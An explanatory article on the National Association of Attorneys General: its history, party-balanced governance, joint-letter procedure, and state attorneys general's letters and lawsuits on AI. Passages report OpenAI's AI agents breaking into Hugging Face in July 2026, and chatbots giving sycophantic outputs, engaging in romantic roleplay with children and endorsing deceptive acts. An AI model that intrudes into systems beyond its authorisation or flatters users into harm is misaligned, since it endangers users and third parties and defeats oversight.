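# The National Association of Attorneys General: history, structure and role in technology policy

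## What the association is and who runs it

The National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG) is the professional association of the chief legal officers of the 50 US states, the District of Columbia and five territories (American Samoa, Guam, the Northern Mariana Islands, Puerto Rico and the US Virgin Islands). It has an office in Washington, D.C., and traces its origins to 1907. NAAG trains the lawyers who work for these officials, holds meetings, helps states investigate companies jointly, and circulates joint letters on public policy. An Executive Committee of thirteen attorneys general governs the association, and its presidency alternates between the two major political parties each year.

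### The office, and why 56 of them need a forum

Each of the 56 jurisdictions has an attorney general who serves as its chief legal officer, according to NAAG's *Find my AG*. People commonly call all of them state attorneys general, including those of the territories. Each has one vote in NAAG.

A state attorney general defends the state against lawsuits and brings cases on its behalf. Montana law requires its attorney general to "prosecute or defend all causes" in which the state has an interest, according to the Montana Department of Justice's *Complaint for Declaratory Relief and Accounting* (2023). Attorneys general mostly deal with technology companies by suing them. Their main tool is consumer protection law, meaning state law against unfair or deceptive business practices. They also use antitrust law, and *State Attorneys General Can Enforce Federal Laws the Executive Branch Won’t*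 (Noll, 2026) describes them using it against corporations where the federal executive has stopped enforcing the law.

How an office uses these powers depends a good deal on who holds it. *New wave of Democratic attorneys general may reshape the justice system* (Brown, 2026) reported that the Democratic victories of November 2026 could have major effects on which alleged crimes states investigate and which lawsuits they file. The law firm WilmerHale's *2026 State Attorney General Elections* (2026) counts 11 new attorneys general who take office in January 2027, about a fifth of NAAG's potential membership. Democrats took Republican-held offices in Georgia, Iowa, Ohio and Texas, and also in Kansas if the expected result there holds.

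A company that sells nationwide therefore faces 56 separate offices, each with its own statutes, budget and politics, and no authority beyond its borders. Small offices can hardly take on a large antitrust or data case alone, so attorneys general usually turn to a multistate action, in which several of them investigate or sue together, each under their own legal authority. NAAG often acts as the point of contact in such cases. When Ohio's Dave Yost became NAAG's president in December 2022, he told members that the association existed to let them learn from each other and "join our resources to better serve the voters we answer to," NAAG reported at the time.

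NAAG has none of its members' powers. It does not enforce statutes or write regulations, and its staff act as the members' agent only when members direct them to. It also cannot bind anyone. Under its constitution, which the Office of the Utah Attorney General attached to its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief*, an attorney general may take a position that conflicts with association policy.

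NAAG's constitution allows the association to take legal action in its own name if at least 36 members approve it in a roll call vote, although NAAG is commonly said to be unable to sue. The same number of signatures turns a joint letter into association policy. A vote to take legal action would not give NAAG any state's power to enforce the law, which is why enforcement cases carry the names of states.

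### From St. Louis to Washington

The fullest account of the association's past is *The National Association of Attorneys General* (2018), by Chris Toth, then its executive director. Toth dates its beginning to September 1907, when a group of attorneys general met in St. Louis, Missouri, to discuss possible cooperation on antitrust issues involving the Standard Oil Company. They met regularly after that. According to the Utah and Montana complaints, the founders set NAAG up to coordinate multistate antitrust litigation. Toth's account is not conclusive, since he was writing 111 years later for NAAG's own press, but it fits better with what followed, because an association that ran for decades without staff could not have coordinated much litigation.

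NAAG is well over a century old, but the organization that now runs its meetings and circulates its letters dates from 1980. The Council of State Governments, based in Lexington, Kentucky, took over NAAG's planning and administration in 1936-37, and did the same work for the National Governors Association. NAAG first employed staff in 1971, through a committee with an office in Raleigh, North Carolina, and a federal grant to publish a book on the powers and duties of attorneys general. Talk of a Washington presence began in 1973, and in 1975 NAAG accepted the Council's offer of a part-time attorney there. In 1980 it closed the Raleigh office, separated from the Council and opened a Washington office with its own staff.

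### Legal status

NAAG is an unincorporated association under District of Columbia law, which treats such an association as separate from its members and allows it to hold property and be sued in its own name.

NAAG's tax status rests on a January 1985 Internal Revenue Service ruling, which Montana's lawyers filed in court. NAAG had asked whether donors could deduct gifts to it. The agency considered who had created the association, who controlled its board and spending, who paid for it, and whether its money would serve public purposes. It concluded that NAAG "is an instrumentality of the States" and that gifts to it were deductible as gifts for the states' use. The agency gave no opinion on any other income tax question and barred anyone from citing the ruling as precedent. Utah and Montana later argued that, as an instrumentality of the states, NAAG must follow their laws on public money,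 a conclusion the agency had not drawn.

The NAAG Mission Foundation, a separate Delaware corporation, pays for much of NAAG's training and other programs. It dates from 2000 and began with money left over from the 1998 tobacco settlement. The foundation is a 501(c)(3) charity, the usual tax category for American nonprofits. NAAG itself is not, although Wikipedia describes it as one. The two organizations are closely linked. As of 2018, according to Toth, NAAG's four officers sat on the foundation's seven-member board, NAAG's Executive Committee chose the other three directors, and NAAG's executive director was also the foundation's chief executive.

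### How parties replaced regions

NAAG groups its members into four regions, with 14 jurisdictions in the East, 11 in the Midwest, 13 in the South and 18 in the West. Until late 2022, the chairs of the four regions sat on a twelve-member Executive Committee, and the four officers (president, president-elect, vice president and immediate past president) each had to come from a different region. Terms lasted one year.

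These rules did not balance the parties among the officers. The four officers listed in the committee's minutes for 15 November 2022, another of Montana's exhibits, were all Democrats: president Tom Miller of Iowa, president-elect Josh Stein of North Carolina, vice president Ellen Rosenblum of Oregon and immediate past president Karl Racine of the District of Columbia. One came from each region, as the constitution required. Several Republican attorneys general had left the association by then.

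At that November meeting the committee unanimously approved amendments. The full membership adopted the new constitution on 6 December, and it took effect the next day.

| | 2018 constitution | Constitution of December 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Committee | 12 members | 13 members |
| Who nominates officers | Regions | Party caucuses |
| Presidency | No party rule | Alternates between the parties each year |
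| Other seats | Four regional chairs, the Mission Foundation chair, three members the president appoints | Finance Committee chair, four members the president appoints, four the president-elect appoints |
| Finance Committee chair | No party rule | From the party that does not hold the presidency |
| Co-chairs of other committees | From different parties if possible | Must be from different parties |
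| President's annual initiative | President's own choice | Needs the Executive Committee's confirmation |

Some members were uneasy about the change. Aaron Frey of Maine asked how it would affect states with few people and small offices, and said he worried about the loss of regional identity. Ashley Moody of Florida answered that the members' shared work had become more national and less regional. The regions kept their own chairs and meetings but lost their seats on the committee. Bridget Hill of Wyoming asked about a future attorney general who belonged to neither party. Miller said the members could deal with that when it happened. Under the constitution they adopted, an independent still has no way to become an officer.

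The reformers also wanted the party out of the presidency to hold a majority on the Executive Committee. The new constitution has no explicit rule to that effect, but the way seats are filled can produce that majority. Alternation between the parties splits the four officers two and two, and the Finance Committee chair comes from the party out of the presidency. If the president and the president-elect each then appoint four members of their own party, the president's party has six seats and the other party has seven, so the president's party cannot win a vote on its own when everyone is present. An older version of NAAG's *Executive Committee* page, from Rosenblum's presidency, lists six Democrats, including Rosenblum, and seven Republicans.

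The caucuses seem to influence the appointed seats as well. The Democratic side nominated Charity Clark of Vermont before she joined the committee in 2025, according to Legal Newsline's *Attorney General Clark Joins Executive Committee of National Association of Attorneys General* (2025). "Bipartisan" would describe how the association works now better than "nonpartisan," the word used on NAAG's *About the National Association of Attorneys General* page. The Democratic Attorneys General Association and the Republican Attorneys General Association, which Ballotpedia's *National Association of Attorneys General* lists as separate bodies, do the openly partisan work.

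### The officers, and the question of 2027

Members elect the officers once a year by majority vote. Anyone may nominate a candidate from the floor, as long as the candidate belongs to the party whose turn it is. Most of the deciding probably happens beforehand. The NAAG's *Capital Forum* (2025) agenda, for the winter meeting in Washington, schedules half an hour for the Executive Committee on the first morning, the next half hour for the caucuses, and 45 minutes for the business session of the whole membership. Only attorneys general and their staff could attend that part of the day, in person, by phone or online.

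NAAG announced on 12 December 2025 that its members had chosen their leaders for 2026: William Tong of Connecticut as president, Marty Jackley of South Dakota as president-elect, Brian Schwalb of the District of Columbia as vice president and John Formella of New Hampshire as immediate past president. Tong and Schwalb are Democrats, and Jackley and Formella are Republicans, according to State AG Report's *Leadership Changes at NAAG and RAGA, New Appointments in Virginia AG Office*.

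Anyone who checks earlier years against the list of past presidents that NAAG keeps on its website will go wrong. The list leaves out Miller's term in 2022, puts the next three presidents a year too early and then stops. Minutes, election announcements and leadership pages give a different sequence:

| Year | President | Party | President in NAAG's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Tom Miller, Iowa | Democrat | Dave Yost |
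| 2023 | Dave Yost, Ohio | Republican | Ellen Rosenblum |
| 2024 | Ellen Rosenblum, Oregon | Democrat | John Formella |
| 2025 | John Formella, New Hampshire | Republican | none |
| 2026 | William Tong, Connecticut | Democrat | none |

The immediate past president is not always a former president. Stein, who was due to become president in 2023, stepped aside so that a Republican could go first under the new rules, and took the past president's seat without having been president. NAAG's *New Hampshire Attorney General John Formella Elected as President* records that the seat went to Letitia James of New York in 2025. She had not been president either. Both were Democrats serving beside a Republican president, so giving them the seat kept the officers evenly split between the parties even when no former Democratic president was available.

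Jackley, who served as president in 2015-16, is next in line for 2027, but members must still vote, and only a serving attorney general can hold office. The date of the vote is also uncertain. Elections have normally taken place at the Capital Forum in December, but Singer, Stempson and colleagues (2025), in *NAAG's Farewell "Capital Forum" 2025*, called that year's meeting "technically the last" to take place in December in Washington. The executive director had already suggested a move to the spring in November 2022. The constitution allows for a later vote, because a term can end either with the calendar year or with the handover after an election. No result for 2027 was public by early December 2026.

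Each president chooses a presidential initiative, a topic the association gives priority during their year, usually with a conference. Formella's was opioids. Tong's is "Driving Down Costs for American Families", which includes price-fixing of generic drugs, organized retail crime and algorithms that push up housing costs. Since the 2022 reform, the president has had to submit the topic to the Executive Committee. Rosenblum asked at the time what this meant, and was told that members would have notice of the topic and the committee could offer guidance. The initiative is a good indication of what the association will discuss that year, but it doesn't commit any attorney general to a particular case.

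### Staff, centers and training

The Executive Committee hires the executive director, who hires the staff and runs the association from day to day. Brian Kane has had the job since September 2022. He previously worked in the Idaho attorney general's office, which he joined in 2001 and where he rose to chief deputy, according to NAAG. The staff's proposed budget for 2023 included about $7.1 million for salaries and benefits.

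Three centers do much of NAAG's specialist work. The Center for Supreme Court Advocacy helps states prepare for the US Supreme Court by holding practice arguments and editing their briefs. As of 2018, it also hosted six assistant attorneys general a year as fellows. The Center for Tobacco and Public Health grew out of NAAG's duties under the Master Settlement Agreement, the 1998 settlement between states and the large tobacco companies. The Center for Consumer Protection matters most for technology. It began as a unit of NAAG's training institute and is now a separate center. It supports the state lawyers who bring consumer cases and works with federal agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission, according to NAAG.

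The Executive Committee founded the National Attorneys General Training and Research Institute in 2007 because the staff of attorneys general had too little training. In 2008 the institute held 13 courses for 800 students. By 2016-17 it offered 105 courses to more than 5,000 students, free of charge to them and their offices. Trial skills such as taking depositions and arguing appeals were among the most popular subjects. Instructors also traveled to individual offices to train many lawyers at once.

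More recent figures are harder to compare. *The National Association of Attorneys General Welcomes You!*, NAAG's 2025 page for new attorneys general, reports more than 130 meetings and trainings a year, but it combines courses with conferences and does not give the number of students. According to the budget papers, NAAG planned to spend $1.6 million on training in 2022, and staff proposed at least $1.85 million for 2023. The program has probably not shrunk since Toth described it, but it is unclear whether it still reaches 5,000 people a year.

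## How a joint letter is proposed, signed and sent

Attorneys general and their staff write the joint letters that go out under NAAG's name, and NAAG's staff circulate them and collect the signatures. NAAG calls them policy letters, but they are also called sign-on or endorsement letters. Most concern a bill in Congress, but some go to federal agencies or to companies, as Toth noted in 2018.

The law firm Kelley Drye, in an explainer by former state assistant attorneys general, says NAAG's role is to organize calls about a draft and gather signatures. The attorneys general's offices make any revisions. Anyone who wants a joint letter therefore has to persuade attorneys general rather than NAAG. Kelley Drye, which sells help with this, gives its readers much the same advice.

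NAAG's current procedure dates from May 2026. An earlier version, dated February 2024, has the same outline but a different way of signing.

### Finding four sponsors

At least two Democratic and two Republican attorneys general must sponsor a letter before NAAG will circulate it. In 2018 one sponsor from each party was enough. The higher minimum was in place by February 2024, so a single attorney general who breaks with their party can no longer get a letter into circulation. NAAG's website describes the sponsors less precisely as four attorneys general "of different parties", which could be misread as allowing three from one party.

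The choice of sponsors probably affects the rest of the process. A Republican or Democratic office with two weeks to decide on a letter about technology will want to know which attorneys general from its own party are sponsoring it. An attorney general who belongs to neither party can sign a letter but cannot be one of its four required sponsors.

A proposal that fails at this stage leaves no public record. If the organizers cannot find a second sponsor from one of the parties, NAAG does not circulate the letter, and the organizers can drop the idea or send the letter themselves.

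### Settling the text

The sponsors give NAAG a draft of the letter and a "Dear Colleague" letter, which summarizes the draft and lists email addresses for the lead contacts. NAAG helps with formatting if the sponsors ask.

Once NAAG has circulated the draft, nobody can change it, even to correct the grammar. An office that finds a mistake has to contact the lead states, which can either leave the mistake in or circulate a new version, voiding every signature on the first. The rule prevents sponsors from collecting signatures for a mild letter and then making it harsher.

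Bargaining also has to happen before a letter circulates, so sponsors must decide early whether they want a broad text that most offices can accept or sharper demands that some will refuse. A letter with sharper demands can still draw nearly as many signatures. In August 2025, 44 attorneys general signed a letter that warned AI companies about child safety but proposed no specific enforcement action. That December, 42 signed a letter asking AI companies for meetings and for commitments by 16 January 2026, according to Inside Investigator's *Tong, 41 other AGs turn to AI execs*. A letter that November against a federal ban on state AI laws drew only 36 signatures, so the subject may matter more than the tone.

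### Ten business days

Sponsors set the deadline for signatures, which must be at least ten business days (two weeks) after NAAG circulates the letter. If the sponsors correct an error on the last day and recirculate the letter, the total wait is at least four weeks.

NAAG's process is slow when Congress is about to vote. A longer deadline gives hesitant offices more time to read the draft and consult their own lawyers, but the bill may change in the meantime, and the sponsors cannot update the letter to match. Attorneys general in a hurry can send a letter without NAAG, in which case they don't need the ten days or the four sponsors.

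Sponsors can also return to a subject in a later letter. In one letter on NAAG's list of recent letters, 40 attorneys general urged Congress to advance the Senate version of the Kids Online Safety Act. *45 State and Territory Attorneys General Press Congress to Protect Kids Online* (Jeter, 2026) reports that NAAG sent another letter supporting that version in November 2026, on behalf of 45 attorneys general.

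### Signing

NAAG emails the draft and the summary to the attorneys general, all staff authorized to sign for them, and any other staff an office has asked to include. The person answering for the office follows a link in the email, logs in to a NAAG account, finds their jurisdiction on a page listing all the states and territories, and chooses "confirm" or "reject". NAAG keeps that person's name, title and email address for its audit trail.

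Under the 2024 version, offices filled in a response form instead. An attorney general could also email NAAG directly, but NAAG told anyone else who emailed to use the form. A separate password-protected page showed which jurisdictions had signed and the running total. The 2026 procedure has no separate tracking page and does not mention a running total.

New attorneys general send NAAG an image of their signature with the first letter they join, and under the current procedure NAAG keeps it for later letters. An authorized staff member can then add the attorney general's signature to a letter with a click. A signature shows that the office agreed to the text, but not necessarily that the attorney general read it closely.

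A letter needs signatures from 36 of the 56 offices, regardless of how many respond. It therefore fails if 21 offices don't sign, whether they choose "reject" or never answer. Sponsors need to follow up with silent offices as well as persuade doubtful ones.

### What happens at the deadline

If the letter has 36 signatures, NAAG puts it on its letterhead, coordinates press releases with the signing offices and sends it to the recipients on those offices' behalf. The letter is then association policy.

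If a letter has too few signatures to become association policy, NAAG returns it to the sponsors with the signatures attached and the seals of the sponsoring attorneys general at the top. The states may then send it themselves, without further involvement from NAAG. A letter with 35 signatures can still reach Congress on the same day and with the same wording, but the sponsors lose NAAG's name, its help with the press, and the right to call the letter association policy.

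The procedure refers to "36 signatory states", but NAAG also counts the territories and the District of Columbia. Thirty-six is about 64% of the 56 jurisdictions, more than the "majority" that NAAG mentions on its website, which would be 29. The party quota applies only to the four sponsors, so a letter with 34 signatures from one party and two from the other would meet the written rules.

Most letters that get enough signatures get well over the number they need. The ten most recent on NAAG's list in the fall of 2026 had between 40 and 50 signatures, with a median of 45. Three of them, on illegal robocalls, had 49 or 50. The list leaves out letters that fell short, so it doesn't show how often sponsors fail. Sponsors may also avoid subjects where they expect a close result.

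### Resolutions and interim policy

A policy letter is one of three ways NAAG can adopt a position. Toth's 2018 account also describes resolutions, which members voted on at a business session of the whole association. A resolution needed one sponsor from each party, and members approved it by voice vote unless five asked for a roll call. It then needed 36 votes in favor, the same number needed to take legal action.

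An office that ignores a letter in effect votes against it, whereas a voice vote on a resolution counts only the members present. A resolution could therefore pass with far fewer than 36 supporters and leave no list of who they were. A letter takes longer, but anyone can check who signed it.

Toth names the third method, Executive Committee interim policy, without explaining it. Presumably the committee uses it to take a position between meetings of the full membership. In 2018 the committee made all its decisions by simple majority, which would be seven of today's thirteen members. Members approved changes to the constitution in December 2022, so the details of both methods may be different now. Even so, a position cited as "NAAG policy" may not have been signed by 36 attorneys general.

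### Three letters on AI

| | August 2025 | November 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Child safety and chatbots | Proposed federal ban on state AI laws | Federal regulation of AI |
| Recipients | AI companies | Congressional leaders | Congressional leaders |
| Lead states | Illinois, North Carolina, South Carolina, Tennessee | New Hampshire, New York, North Carolina, Utah | New York |
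| Signatures | 44 | 36 | 26 |
| States | 42 | 32 | 24 |
| Other jurisdictions | American Samoa, Northern Mariana Islands | American Samoa, District of Columbia, Northern Mariana Islands, US Virgin Islands | American Samoa, District of Columbia |
| Compared with 36 | 8 over | Exactly 36 | 10 short |

The August 2025 letter had two Republican sponsors, Jonathan Skrmetti of Tennessee and Alan Wilson of South Carolina, and two Democratic ones, Kwame Raoul of Illinois and Jeff Jackson of North Carolina. It had 44 signatories in total, but NAAG's page for the letter lists these four lead states separately from the other 40 signatories.

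The November 2025 letter had exactly as many signatures as it needed. John Formella of New Hampshire, then NAAG's president, led it with Derek Brown of Utah, Letitia James of New York and Jackson. NAAG sent it on 25 November for 36 attorneys general, 32 of them from states. American Samoa's signature counted as much as California's. If any one of the 36 had refused and nobody else had signed, the letter would have gone back to its sponsors without NAAG's letterhead.

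Support had been wider in May 2025, when 40 attorneys general signed a letter against a similar proposal, according to Kelley Drye's *State AGs Push Back (Again) Against Proposed State Law AI Ban*. The November letter had eight fewer signers than the August child safety letter, but the change in membership was much larger. Fifteen attorneys general who had signed in August did not sign in November, while seven who had not signed in August did. Sponsors evidently cannot assume that the coalition behind one AI letter will support the next.

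The September 2026 letter followed a July incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans with Comprehensive Framework* (Illinois Attorney General's Office, 2026) names all 26 signatories and does not mention NAAG. The newsletter Connecticut Daily Intel reported in *Connecticut and Other States Urge Congress to Regulate AI* (2026) that James led the group, and identified one Republican in the group, Gentner Drummond of Oklahoma.

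That letter was ten signatures short and had only one known Republican signer, while NAAG requires two Republican sponsors. American Samoa's attorney general might conceivably have been a second Republican, but the letter would still have been ten signatures short. There is no sign that anyone submitted it to NAAG, so calling it a failed NAAG letter would be wrong. NAAG's list of its latest news has no items between those of 9 and 29 September. With so little Republican support, the letter probably could not have entered circulation.

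In early August, 15 Republican attorneys general led by Brenna Bird of Iowa had written to OpenAI about the same incident, demanding that it preserve records and stop certain cybersecurity tests. Oklahoma was the only state to sign both letters, so 40 attorneys general signed at least one, more than the 36 NAAG requires. A narrow letter about the incident itself might have reached 36 signatures, but the sponsors of the September letter would have had to give up most of what they were asking Congress to do.

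### How to read a letter

Readers of a joint letter, or of a news story about one, can work out most of what the letter represents by checking five things.

1. Whose letterhead is it on? NAAG's letterhead means that at least 36 attorneys general signed. State seals mean either that the letter fell short or that NAAG never handled it, and the seals alone will not show which. News stories are a poor guide here. heise online's *Child safety* credited the August 2025 warning to "The U.S. Attorney's Association", although NAAG had only circulated and sent what the attorneys general wrote. (US attorneys are federal prosecutors and have nothing to do with NAAG.) Kelley Drye finds that people commonly use "NAAG" for any group of attorneys general acting together, and calls this a misnomer.

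2. Who sponsored it? The lead states answer for the text, and their staff can explain why a sentence is there. Two sponsors from each party is consistent with NAAG's procedure but does not prove that NAAG was involved, because any coalition can choose its leaders that way.

3. How many signed? It is best to count the names. For the November 2025 letter, Reuters' *Dozens of state attorneys general urge US Congress not to block AI* (2025) gave 35 states and the District of Columbia, which turns three territories into states. Riley (2025), in *AGs Urge Congress To Reject Trump's Ban On State AI Laws*, gave 32 states, which is correct but leaves out the other four jurisdictions. MLex's *State AI law ban would put US behind, AGs tell Congress* (2025) repeated a figure of 37 from Connecticut's attorney general. ABC News' *23 states urge Congress to regulate AI* (2026) missed one of the 24 states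 on the September 2026 letter, though its own article names them all. Even NAAG (2025) lists Nebraska among the November signatories on one page and Nevada in its press release. Nevada is probably right, since the North Carolina Department of Justice's *Attorney General Jeff Jackson Leads Bipartisan Coalition Opposing Potential Ban* (2025) has it too, but the signature pages of the letter are the place to settle such a point.

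4. How do the parties divide? Signature lists usually leave out party, so this takes some looking up. The word "bipartisan" is not much help. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI* (2026) used it for the September coalition, in which Drummond may have been the only Republican.

5. Who is missing? An absent attorney general may oppose the letter, dislike one paragraph, have missed the deadline or want nothing to do with NAAG. Alabama, Missouri, Montana and Texas were all missing in November 2025, and all four had withdrawn from the association in 2021 or 2022, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke. Missouri had signed the August letter, however, so its history with NAAG cannot be the whole explanation. South Dakota's Marty Jackley, whom members elected president-elect of NAAG weeks later, did not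 sign in November either. Colorado was also missing, but its attorney general opposed the ban. Weiser, in *Attorney General Phil Weiser letter to Congress RE: AI Moratorium Comment*, urged Congress to reject a blanket moratorium and explained that he would accept federal preemption in most areas if strong federal rules came with it.

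## How AI joined privacy and consumer protection, and what the letters achieved

State attorneys general could take on AI companies under existing consumer protection law, which applies to almost anything a company sells. An attorney general who thinks a company has misled parents about a chatbot can proceed much as they would over a mislabeled toy. Vermont's attorney general, Charity Clark, called AI "a new frontier for consumer protection" in May 2025, according to Vermont Business Magazine's *AG Clark leads bipartisan letter to Congress opposing amendment*. State privacy laws had also begun to cover AI. In November 2025 NAAG counted twenty states with comprehensive privacy laws, most of which let people opt out of high-risk automated decisions and require companies to assess the risks.

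### From computer crime to chatbots

Judging roughly from the titles of past presidential initiatives listed on its website, NAAG's attention seems to have moved from criminals who use computers to the companies that sell the technology. Bill Lockyer of California chose "Technology and Crimefighting" for 2003-04, and Jon Bruning of Nebraska chose "Virtual World—Real Crime" for 2009-10. Doug Gansler of Maryland chose "Privacy in the Digital Age" for 2012-13, and in 2022 Tom Miller of Iowa's initiative was "Consumer Protection 2.0: Tech Threats and Tools".

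Attorneys general also wrote to companies about online safety before they wrote to them about AI, and the later AI letters dealt with much the same harms. NAAG sent TikTok and Snapchat a letter from 44 attorneys general, who wanted parents to be able to monitor their children's accounts with parental control apps. In March 2024, 41 attorneys general asked Meta to protect Facebook and Instagram users from scammers taking over their accounts.

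A single NAAG committee now handles AI, internet safety, privacy and data security. Only one of its four stated objectives mentions AI, which suggests that NAAG added AI to an older agenda. Clark and Tim Griffin of Arkansas have co-chaired the committee since May 2026. In Vermont Business Magazine's *Charity Clark appointed co-chair of national AI committee* (2026), Clark's office described the committee's mission as leading 52 attorneys general in their advocacy for consumer protection online. NAAG more modestly calls the committee a resource and a forum, which is probably more accurate, since a policy letter needs four sponsors and 36 signatures regardless of the committee's position.

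The co-chairs agree more about chatbots and children than about Congress's role in regulating AI. Both signed the 2025 letters to AI companies and opposed the first proposed federal ban on state AI laws, but only Clark signed the November 2025 letter against the next one. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Griffin joined the Republican letter to OpenAI and Clark joined the mostly Democratic letter to Congress.

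Faisal Sheikh, a NAAG lawyer and the committee's staff contact, writes an occasional "AI + Emerging Tech Brief" for attorney general offices. The May 2026 issue covered legal privilege and AI tools, public records requests about AI use, and false results in AI legal research. In August, Sheikh wrote about the future of legal work and a small law firm built around Anthropic's Claude. He also described a Stanford study that found 11 chatbots endorsed users' actions substantially more often than people did, even when the actions involved deception or illegality. Most of this material would help an office use AI rather than investigate AI companies, but the Stanford study is directly relevant to chatbot cases.

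NAAG's training is also practical, and has included a course on virtual currency investigations and a series on AI tools for legal research. NAAG also set up a Center on Cyber and Technology to help offices understand new technology and investigate cybercrime, but the NAAG website no longer lists it among its centers.

### The main letters

| Date | Recipients | Request | Sent by NAAG? | What followed |
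|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Congress | Act on the use of AI to exploit children | Yes | A 2024 bill for an expert commission |
| May 2025 | Congress | Reject a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws | Not confirmed | The Senate removed the ban 99-1 |
| August 2025 | 12 AI companies | Protect children from sexualized chatbot conversations | Yes | A more detailed letter in December |
| 2025 | Search engines and payment platforms | Do more against deepfake sexual images | NAAG lists the letters | None known |
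| November 2025 | Congressional leaders | Reject a moratorium on state AI laws | Yes | Congress left it out of the defense bill; Trump signed an executive order |
| December 2025 | 13 AI companies | Add safeguards against "sycophantic and delusional" outputs | Not confirmed | Several states subpoenaed OpenAI in June 2026 |
| 2026 | Congressional leaders | Oppose the KIDS Act, a House bill on children's internet safety | Yes | None known |
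| November 2026 | Congressional leaders | Pass the Senate version of the Kids Online Safety Act | Yes | Too recent to judge |

The May and December 2025 letters could both have gone through NAAG, since each had more than 36 signatures and two lead states from each party. The lead states' announcements do not mention the association, but this is weak evidence that NAAG was not involved. *Attorney General Murrill leads 44 states in demanding companies end predatory AI*, the Louisiana Attorney General's announcement of the August letter, does not mention NAAG either, even though NAAG sent that letter.

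The committee's page on NAAG's website shows the summary of the deepfake letters under two other headlines, one about the Kids Online Safety Act and one about state AI laws, so it is safer to open each letter than to rely on the summaries.

Of the letters, the 2023 one most plausibly led to a bill. NAAG announced in June 2024 that Representative Nick Langworthy, a New York Republican, had sponsored legislation written "following" the letter, with 16 cosponsors from both parties. The bill would create a commission to recommend ways for police and prosecutors to deal with child exploitation crimes committed with AI. NAAG endorsed it in another letter, from 44 attorneys general. The timing and subject suggest that the 2023 letter had some influence, though NAAG has an interest in presenting it that way, and a commission is a fairly modest request.

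The first letter on the Kids Online Safety Act achieved less, since attorneys general had to repeat the request in November 2026, according to Jeter.

### The preemption dispute

In May 2025 the House Energy and Commerce Committee added an amendment to a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing any law on AI or automated decision-making for ten years. Clark and 39 other attorneys general objected that Congress would be removing state protections without replacing them with federal ones. The ban had been cut to five years by the time the Senate rejected it 99-1 on 1 July. Even the five-year version would have blocked at least 200 state laws, according to a count by the advocacy group Public Citizen reported in Bloomberg Government's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025).

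The North Carolina Department of Justice later claimed that a bipartisan group of attorneys general had "successfully defeated" the proposal. Insurance Journal's *Dozens of State Attorneys General Urge Congress Not to Block AI Laws* (2025) reports more cautiously that the vote followed a campaign by attorneys general and state lawmakers of both parties. A letter from Sen. Markey's office adds governors and advocates to the coalition.

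The vote is a reason not to give the attorneys general too much credit. At least 25 of the 26 senators from the 13 states whose attorneys general had not signed the May letter still voted against the ban. The letter may well have made it easier for Republican senators to oppose this part of their own party's bill, because Republican attorneys general had signed it, but it cannot explain why the Senate was nearly unanimous.

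President Trump revived the idea that November, calling for one federal standard instead of 50 state ones, and supporters tried to put preemption into the annual defense bill. On 25 November, 36 attorneys general asked Congress to reject preemption. They pointed to state laws on deepfakes, voter deception, rent-setting algorithms and spam calls. States "must be empowered to apply existing laws and formulate new approaches", they wrote, as quoted in California Insider's *Tech Companies Should Curb Sycophantic and Delusional AI Outputs, Attorneys General Say*.

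A week later, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise said the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for preemption but that he was looking at other options, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). In Fox News' *Artificial intelligence will be a ‘fundamental infrastructure’ for every company*, Senate Majority Leader John Thune called the proposal controversial and spoke of finding something that "preserves states' rights". Thune's concern was close to that of the attorneys general, but Scalise was objecting to the choice of bill, and Congress might have dropped the preemption language without any letter.

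On 11 December Trump signed an executive order that told the US Attorney General to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). The privacy group EPIC argues that a president cannot cancel state laws this way. The order nonetheless let the administration pressure states without Congress, so a letter to Congress could do little about it.

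Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act. Before any court ruled, the legislature replaced the act with a narrower law. The new law, which the governor signed on 14 May 2026, mainly requires giving people notice. EPIC complained that it dropped important safety and testing requirements. In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal law would override a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflicted.

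Meanwhile, members of Congress were writing narrower bills. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft that would preempt state laws on the development of AI models for three years but leave states free to regulate how people use them. It would displace a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. Trahan's office said state attorneys general could still enforce the federal standards on transparency, audits and whistleblowers, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Brad Carson, who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the draft would turn the minimum set by state laws into a federal maximum.

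Their next bill, the FRONTIER Act, is narrower still. It would bar states from imposing new duties on developers concerning outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risks. States would keep their generally applicable laws, which presumably include most consumer protection law, and their laws protecting minors. Attorneys general who opted in would receive incident reports and could seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). These terms are considerably better for attorneys general than those of the 2025 amendment, which only took powers away.

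On 19 November Trahan went further and called for "floor preemption", under which state laws stricter than the federal one would survive. Nobody has settled who would decide whether a law is stricter. Congress had not passed any of these proposals into law by the end of November 2026. In September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the 11 had reached the House floor, and Democrats take control of the House in January. The attorneys general have so far got the main thing they asked Congress for, though other opponents and Congress's slowness helped a good deal.

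### Chatbots: from letters to lawsuits

The August 2025 letter followed reports about internal Meta documents, which showed that the company had allowed its AI assistant to "flirt and engage in romantic roleplay with children" as young as eight. The attorneys general told the companies that if they knowingly harmed children, they would answer for it.

The December letter made more specific demands. It went to the same 12 recipients and to Character Technologies, which runs a chatbot service. The attorneys general defined a "sycophantic" output as one that "single-mindedly pursues human approval", Inside Investigator reported. They described five cases in which six people died, including a 14-year-old in Florida and a 16-year-old in California, according to the Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Tong Joins Bipartisan Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025).

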